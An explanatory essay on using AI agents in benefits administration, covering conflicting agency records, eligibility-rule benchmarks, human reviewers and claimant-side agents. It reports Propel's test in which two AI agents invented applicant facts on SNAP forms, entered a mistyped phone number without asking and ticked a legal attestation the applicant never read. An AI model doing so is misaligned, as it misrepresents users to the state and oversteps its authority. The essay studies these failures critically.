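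When records conflict, an AI agent may pick one and pass its choice on as a fact. Suppose a claimant's move is dated March in the address register and June in the tax record. If the agent enters March, the next agency receives that date with no sign that the records conflicted. An agent may also count two matching files as stronger evidence than one, even when one agency copied its data from the other. Fixed rules tend to make the same mistake in every similar case, which is how lawyers and journalists came to recognise the problem with income averaging. An agent could resolve two nearly identical cases differently, which would make the complaints harder to connect.

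Agents can also write the reasons for a decision, which Michigan's fraud notices and some Robodebt notices left out. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care, and for more than a year and a half no one on the state's staff could explain how it worked, according to Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who sued the state, in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. An agent could list the records behind each decision in plain words, in the claimant's own language, and describe the evidence that would change the result.

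A well-written explanation may not describe how the software actually reached its answer, and it can make a weak case look settled. A caseworker who reads "the claimant emigrated in 2021" may not open the travel file, where the only evidence is a missing flight record. If the summary goes to another agency without the file, staff there cannot check it. To be useful, an explanation has to link to the records and mention the searches that found nothing.

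### How well models apply eligibility rules

The tests of AI models in 2026 mostly concern the rules, and the results depend heavily on the model and the task.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefits Bench, first version, June 2026 | Answer questions about SNAP | Best model, Claude Fable 5: 71.7% correct |
| *Confidently Wrong*, July 2026 | Apply the English language rule for British citizenship | Frontier models: 100%; GPT-5-nano: 48.8% |
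| Propel's test of consumer agents | Fill in SNAP applications in two states | Neither agent entered all the details correctly |

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the AI testing company Vals AI, contains 459 scenarios with marking criteria validated by SNAP policy experts. Vals AI tested models on their own, with web search, in longer conversations, and with web search and longer conversations combined. It concluded that how models use their tools matters more than what they already know, because SNAP rules keep changing. It also judged that no general-purpose model was reliable enough to guide people on SNAP.

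That judgement is already somewhat out of date. Vals AI has stopped running this version because scores had levelled off, and AI companies have released stronger models since June. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Dave Guarino, a researcher who works on SNAP technology, reports trying about 45 models on one question about the programme's limits on savings. Newer models did much better than older ones. One question can't show how accurate they are overall, but the result supports the impression that a score from early 2026 understates what an agency could buy now.

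*Confidently Wrong* (2026) gave eight language models the rules and structured information about applicants, asked whether each person was eligible, and compared the answers with those of a conventional program that applies the rules as formal logic. The frontier models that took the English language test made no mistakes. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, was right less than half the time on a yes-or-no question. An agency that tested a strong model and then ran its caseload on a cheap one could therefore get very different results from the same instructions. The paper warns that even frontier models can fail on longer chains of exceptions, in which one exception overrides another. Benefit law contains many such chains, which the conventional program handles without difficulty once somebody has encoded them.

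This suggests dividing the work, with an AI model extracting the date and amount from a photographed payslip and ordinary software applying the benefit formula. In their Medicaid article, Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy of Stanford recommend a similar limit. They would use AI for objective tasks and for approving eligible people at scale, and they consider subjective judgements riskier. Their main example is whether a person is "medically frail" and so exempt from the work requirement. Most states plan to look for frail people in Medicaid claims data, but a new applicant has no claims yet. In *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, Basu and Berkowitz (2026) used survey data on 75,043 Medicaid enrollees in 17 states to simulate how existing state rules identify frail adults, and they argue for redesigning those rules. A better model could read the claims more accurately, but it would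 not find a diagnosis that nobody has recorded.

Compounding depends most directly on whether a model corrects mistakes passed on from earlier steps. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind in American bankruptcy law. Models had to work out how much of a couple's property was available to creditors. Some versions of a case included amounts marked as already solved and another left them out, so the researchers could see whether those amounts affected the decision. A benefits agency could use the same design by giving an agent the same claim with a correct wage record, with a wrong one and with none, then checking how often the wrong record changed the result.

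There appears to be no published test of whether a model can decide a claim when records from several agencies conflict. Models that apply a rule perfectly to clean data have shown only that they can do the last and easiest part of the job. Research on savings is also at an early stage. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) is a simulation, and the figures for Nevada and Michigan come from the supplier and the state.

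### Missing facts and missing checks

When information is missing, an agent can ask for it, leave a blank or guess. Propel, a company that makes an app for SNAP recipients, tested ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork on online applications in California and Florida, using an invented applicant. Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* reports that both found the right website and got through much of a long form, but tended to guess information the applicant had not given them, including facts that could affect eligibility.

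The applicant had not given a Social Security number. ChatGPT made up a statement on the form that she did not have one and would provide it later, while Claude made up a statement that she had applied for one and was waiting. On a real application, either could have gone into the state's records as her own account, and a later match with Social Security data would have contradicted it, because she did have a number. The agents also cut a mistyped telephone number to ten digits and entered it, and Claude did so without asking even though it had noticed the error. The state therefore could not have called her to resolve the discrepancy.

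Propel calls this test exploratory, and it covered only two products and two states, but it shows that an agent can notice a problem and carry on. Claude also usefully pointed out that the balance on a bank statement differed from the one on the application, which a careful or suspicious caseworker would also have asked about.

Splitting the work among several agents may not add the second check a caseload needs. If one agent links the records, another compares them and a third drafts the letter, each could proceed as if another had checked payroll.

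An agency could assign one agent to look for evidence that the flag is wrong, and withhold the letter until that agent has recorded its search. The check would be independent only if the agent used a source other than the one that produced the flag.

### Do the human reviewers catch mistakes?

Every state's assurance about AI depends on a caseworker making the final decision. Staff did not reliably perform that role in Michigan, where the unemployment agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators had handled.

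Reviewers do better in some settings. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. A technical fault had made their risk tool display some wrong scores. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had also taken the calls, so they could check the score against information of their own, whereas a caseworker who has only an agent's summary of a file has nothing to check the summary against.

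The closest evidence for SNAP caseworkers is a randomised trial cited in *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of telephone queues. Accurate chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, but how best to combine chatbots and caseworkers remained an open problem. Agencies therefore need to know what happens when the tool is wrong and how often staff overrule it. The override rate is easy to collect but can be badly misleading. Suppose, for example, that reviewers examine every flag from the earlier match, which flagged 18,000 ineligible people and 19,600 eligible ones.

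| Reviewers | Wrong flags they correct | Right flags they overturn | Flags they overturn in total | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge cases fairly well | 60% | 10% | 36% | 67% |
| Overturn flags at random | 36% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Approve everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48% |

Reviewers who overturn 36% of flags may be checking cases carefully or not checking them at all. A manager can find out by mixing in cases whose correct answers are already known, without telling reviewers which ones they are. Half of these test cases should be flags that an earlier investigation proved wrong, because reviewers could score well on a test of mostly correct flags by agreeing with every one.

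How the tool presents its recommendation can also affect whether people follow it when it is wrong. In an online nutrition task, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people followed wrong AI suggestions less often when the design made them think for themselves, for instance by choosing an answer before they saw the AI's. Adding explanations alone worked less well. Participants liked the more effective designs least, and staff in an office with a backlog would probably like them even less because they take longer.

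The health sector has drawn up more specific rules. NACHC's *Use Case Best Practice Guide*, which an industry group wrote for developers and Medicaid agencies, calls for a ban on fully automated denials. It says a reviewer should have the underlying records, the authority to override the software and a duty to document the decision. If data are missing or contradictory, the guide says the system should pause, ask for clarification or pass the case to a person, and never deny by default. Robodebt and MiDAS both did the opposite when a claimant failed to answer. The guide does allow a system to approve people quickly when clear evidence shows they are exempt.

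A good rule is to let AI agents approve claims but not refuse them. Their mistakes would then mostly cost the state money, and the state can measure those mistakes by rechecking a sample. Mello and Nagireddy point out that states face pressure in the other direction, since federal rules penalise them for keeping ineligible people enrolled. Human reviewers feel this pressure too, because approving an ineligible household adds to the state's SNAP error rate, while accepting a wrong flag does not.

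### When claimants have agents too

Many of the worst outcomes in these systems happened because people never answered a letter. An AI agent working for a claimant could help by monitoring their post and online account, warning them about a notice, translating it, finding old payslips in their email and drafting a reply. In the earlier example, reducing the share of eligible people who don't answer from 60% to 15% would save 8,820 of them from losing payments they were owed.

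The agency would also have more replies to read. Those from eligible people would more than double, from 7,840 to 16,660. Appeals could grow even faster. Tribunals made only about one decision on the legal basis of averaging for every 1,000 people with Robodebt debts. If agents had helped 5% of those people appeal, there would have been more than 21,000 cases. Centrelink's position would have been harder to sustain, but other claimants would have waited longer for a hearing.

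Applications would increase too. Anyone can file a valid SNAP application with a name, an address and a signature, and that starts a 30-day deadline for the state. This protects people who need help quickly, but an agent can submit such a form in minutes, and caseworkers must then chase the rest. Pennsylvania's human services department alone had nearly 400 vacancies, according to Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*

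Automated applications have gone wrong before. In 2015 the tax software company Intuit added a TurboTax feature that faxed SNAP applications to states and named Intuit as the applicant's representative. Intuit had not coordinated with the states. Some received applications containing only symbols, and the federal government had to issue emergency guidance. Intuit shut the feature down by the end of January, leaving many families unsure of the status of their applications.

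An agent's wrong reply could also be worse for a claimant than no reply. Some answers on Michigan's old questionnaire automatically triggered a fraud finding, and an agent that picked the most plausible answer could not have known which ones did. In Propel's test, both agents ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read the legal statement, though she had not. A person in that position could be accused over a statement that software made in their name.

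Propel proposes that AI agents should prepare applications but never sign them, as volunteers do when they help people with tax forms. Claimants would review anything that could affect their eligibility and keep control of their accounts, and the state would know which applications an agent had helped to prepare. Propel also wants states to track whether those applications are denied more often. That information could help claimants if it exposed a faulty agent, but an agency could also use it as a reason to suspect them. If a state's risk model learned to flag AI-assisted applications, it would single out people who needed help with the form.
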